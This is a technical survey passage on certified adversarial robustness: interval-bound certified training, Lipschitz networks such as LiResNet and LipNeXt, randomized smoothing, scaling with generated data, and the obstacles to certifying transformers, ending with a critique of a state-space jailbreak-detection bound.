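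After training, the software first attacks each correctly classified image. If the attack fails, it tries to certify the image with plain intervals, then linear bound propagation, and finally branch and bound, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results that Melis and colleagues compiled. CC-DIST also uses a teacher, which the student imitates at an internal layer.

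| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

At radius 2/255, adding attacks to training raised certified accuracy by up to nine percentage points. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy but added only about half a point of certified accuracy. Progress at 2/255 also looks smaller when compared with smoothing, since the smoothed network of Blum and colleagues reached 62.6% certified accuracy at that radius in 2020, although its certificates were statistical.

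AD-CERT's lead over the other interval methods is small enough for tuning to matter. In their abstract, Melis and colleagues report an improvement of up to 5.4 points over CC-DIST, but they measured it against their own rerun of CC-DIST, which certified 59.8% at 2/255. The published figure for CC-DIST is 64.6%, which reduces the lead to about half a point. They acknowledge that more tuning could bring the rerun closer to the published result. At 8/255, they also trained three methods with three random seeds each, and AD-CERT certified an average of 35.8%, MTL-IBP 35.1% and CC-DIST 34.7%.

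Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods at single settings. Every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so its published results depend on the trade-off its developers chose. Kaulen's team gave each method the same tuning budget and searched for its full range of best trade-offs. Many of the settings they found beat the published ones on both measures. They conclude that recent progress is much smaller than papers had suggested, especially at larger radii, and that no method is best everywhere. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates.

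### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Comparing networks at the same radius can separate the effect of certification from the difficulty of the task. Melis and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. They also trained a network to copy a teacher network's probabilities, using only unaltered images. This network is close to an undefended one, though it may have gained some robustness from the teacher.

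| CIFAR-10 network | Radius | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unaltered images | 2/255 | 89.9% | 30.7% | not tested |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 |
| AD-CERT student | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Trained on unaltered images | 8/255 | 81.3% | 0.5% | not tested |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0 |
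| AD-CERT student | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, the student's certified accuracy is less than one percentage point below its accuracy under attack, so a better verifier could hardly improve the result. The loss occurs in training, which leaves the student 20 points below its teacher in clean accuracy and 5 points below in accuracy under attack. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the student is less than half a point below its teacher on both measures.

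The "about 0" for the teachers is based on only ten images per teacher. The team allowed 1,000 seconds for each image and certified none. Ten failures out of ten are statistically consistent with a true share of up to about a quarter, but they do show that certifying a teacher takes far longer per image than certifying the student.

### How a Lipschitz constant gives a radius

If a network has an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1, a perturbation changes its score vector by at most the perturbation's l2 length. The certified radius is then the margin between the top two scores divided by √2, so a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.20 and a radius of 1.0 requires about 1.41. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network, without a solver or random sampling.

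A similar argument applies to SortNet under l-infinity attacks. Its units are based on distances instead of weighted sums. If a unit computes the largest difference between its inputs and a stored pattern, changing every input by up to r changes the result by at most r. This bound holds through any number of layers, so each score moves by at most r and the certified radius is half the smallest margin.

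It is difficult to build a large l2 network whose Lipschitz constant is both small and accurately known, because the product of the layers' constants is usually far too high an estimate. Residual networks, which made very deep image classifiers practical, are especially hard to bound tightly. Their blocks compute x + g(x), where g contains several layers. If g has constant 1, the standard bound is 2 for one block and 4,096 for 12 blocks. The bound is exact only if g(x) always points in the same direction as x, which is unlikely in high dimensions.

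LiResNet makes g a single convolution and puts the nonlinear functions between the blocks, so each block is a linear map. Repeated multiplication by the block's matrix gives an accurate estimate of its largest stretching factor. Hu and Zou's team also changed the training loss. The earlier loss increased only the margin over the closest rival class, but on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, that rival changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of the training images early on, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. The new loss increases the margins over all rivals at once.

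LiResNet certified 35.0% of ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 36/255. Hu and Zou's team believe this was the first deterministic result on the dataset. Checking all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. Randomized smoothing, at 110 seconds per image, would take 64 days on one graphics processor, so smoothing papers usually test 500 or 1,000 images.

The team argues that even smoothing's 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable in some security applications. They also claim that the number of samples grows exponentially as the permitted chance falls, but this is wrong. When the votes are unanimous, the lower bound on the top class's probability is a^(1/n), where a is the permitted chance of error and n is the number of samples. Reducing a from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the n needed to keep the same bound.

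### A two-billion-parameter certified network

LipNeXt builds its layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound close to the whole network's true constant. However, an ordinary gradient step leaves a matrix no longer orthogonal. Earlier networks recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every step, which took a lot of time and memory.

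LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrix X directly, replacing it with X·exp(S), where S is a small matrix whose transpose is −S. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so the product is too. Because large networks train with small steps, the first few terms of the series

exp(S) = I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + …

are usually accurate enough. Small errors accumulate, so once per pass the software replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. (The stored matrix is still only orthogonal up to rounding, and a strict proof would need to allow for this.)

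The network must also combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that, when the picture wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel (one layer of numbers arranged like the picture) preserves length only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the channel and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of the four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix them with the rest. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85% to 62%. For the nonlinear step, the network takes absolute values of three quarters of the channels, which never increases the distance between two inputs.

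On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at l2 radius 1.0. A second network of the same size, trained for radius 36/255, had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius. The LipNeXt paper's headline gain of up to 8 points at radius 1.0 is over a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as the largest LipNeXt. At 36/255, the best earlier network had 86 million parameters and was trained on additional generated images. Its certified accuracy was 40.7%, half a point below LipNeXt's, but its clean accuracy was 4.7 points lower.

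Randomized smoothing still certifies more images at radius 1.0. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% in 2019, and Hedayatnia's team certified 64% in 2025. LipNeXt's certificates, however, do not depend on sampling, and each takes a single run of the network.

### Does certified accuracy scale?

The LipNeXt experiments directly tested the effect of model size. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, at l2 radius 1.0, widening the network from about 64 million to one billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameters added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Deepening the network from 32 to 128 layers helped less, adding only 0.6 points while quadrupling the parameters.

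The last doubling in model size, from one to two billion parameters, added 1.3 points at radius 1.0 and 0.9 at radius 36/255 on the full dataset. If the rate at radius 1.0 continued, matching the 2019 smoothing result would take about 11 more doublings. Longer training or more data could change that rate, but increasing size alone looks like an inefficient way to close the gap.

On small datasets, a shortage of training data is the first limit on larger networks. When the LipNeXt team enlarged its CIFAR networks further, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell. One remedy is to generate more training pictures with a diffusion model. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tested this on four Lipschitz networks in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024). They took the extra pictures from earlier work whose diffusion model had learned only from the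 CIFAR-10 training set, so no outside data was involved. They added between 50,000 and 10 million of these pictures and trained on a mixture of 70% generated and 30% real ones.

The extra images raised the best certified accuracy from 64.5% to 69.1% at l2 radius 36/255, with the LOT network. At l-infinity radius 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 39.7% to 41.8%. Almost all of the improvement came from the first million images, whatever the size of the network. By contrast, Altstidl and colleagues cite earlier work on adversarial training in which going from one million to 100 million generated images still added about 2.5 points of accuracy under attack.

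Altstidl's team found that certified accuracy improved most where the extra data most reduced the gap between training and test accuracy. For example, when SortNet trained only on real pictures, removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units to limit overfitting, widened the gap from 4 to 13 points and lowered certified accuracy. With generated pictures, the version without dropout did better. Once the gap has closed, adding more pictures helps little. The team hypothesises that a Lipschitz limit makes training and test losses converge with less data than adversarial training needs.

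After that point, larger networks and longer training still helped. With generated data, certified accuracy rose from 66.6% for the smallest LiResNet tested to 68.1% for the largest. Later results for LipNeXt were similar. Adding generated pictures to the training data raised the certified accuracy of a network with 256 million parameters from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 36/255, and doubling the network's size raised it to 81.7%. At three times that radius, the doubling added only 0.9 points. The larger network was therefore mainly better at recognising pictures and at certifying them against very small changes.

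Generated data does not help every method. When Altstidl and colleagues tried it with a method that mixes attacks and interval bounds, the method performed much worse. They also warn that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, which is more than AD-CERT's lead over its closest published rivals on CIFAR-10. Running each of their configurations just once took about 5,000 GPU hours.

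### Language and vision-language models

Randomized smoothing can in principle certify a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, without any change to the theorem, if the question stays fixed and the model has to choose from a fixed list of answers. The model then acts as an image classifier, and the certificate covers changes to the picture but not to the question. Running a large model 100,000 times would take far more computation than running ResNet-50 as many times.

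Deterministic Lipschitz certificates face a more basic obstacle. Most language and vision-language models are transformers, which use attention to combine different parts of the input, and Hu and Zou's team point out that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, the input might be three numbers, 0, c and −c. The first number's output is a weighted average of all three, with each weight proportional to the exponential of the product of the first number and the number being weighted. This output is 0. If the first number changes to a small value t, the output becomes about (1 + 2c²)t/3, which is t when c = 1 but 67t when c = 10. The multiple of t grows without limit as c increases, so no single constant works for all inputs.

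The team tried replacements for attention with a finite Lipschitz constant, but none certified as many images as LiResNet. They suspect that the known bounds for these replacements are too loose. LipNeXt does not use attention, and its developers leave training on large sets of captioned images to future work.

For text, one recent proposal certifies a much simpler component. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) concerns the detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety rules. It bounds the internal state x_t of a linear recurrence,

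x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t,

when each number in the input u_t may change by up to δ. The method propagates intervals from one step to the next, and the paper describes this as exact because the system is linear.

Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for a single step, but generally not for a sequence of steps. Suppose the state has two entries, each uncertain by δ, and A replaces them with half their sum and half their difference. Applying A twice halves both original entries, so their uncertainty is δ/2. Interval arithmetic still gives δ, because after the first step it treats the two entries as independent. The bound is valid but twice as wide as necessary. Bounds on the state stay exact if A is diagonal, because each entry then depends only on its own past.

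This guarantee covers small numerical changes to the inputs of the recurrence. It does not prove that a language model will refuse a harmful request. It would cover a reworded prompt only if the rewording changed each input by at most δ.
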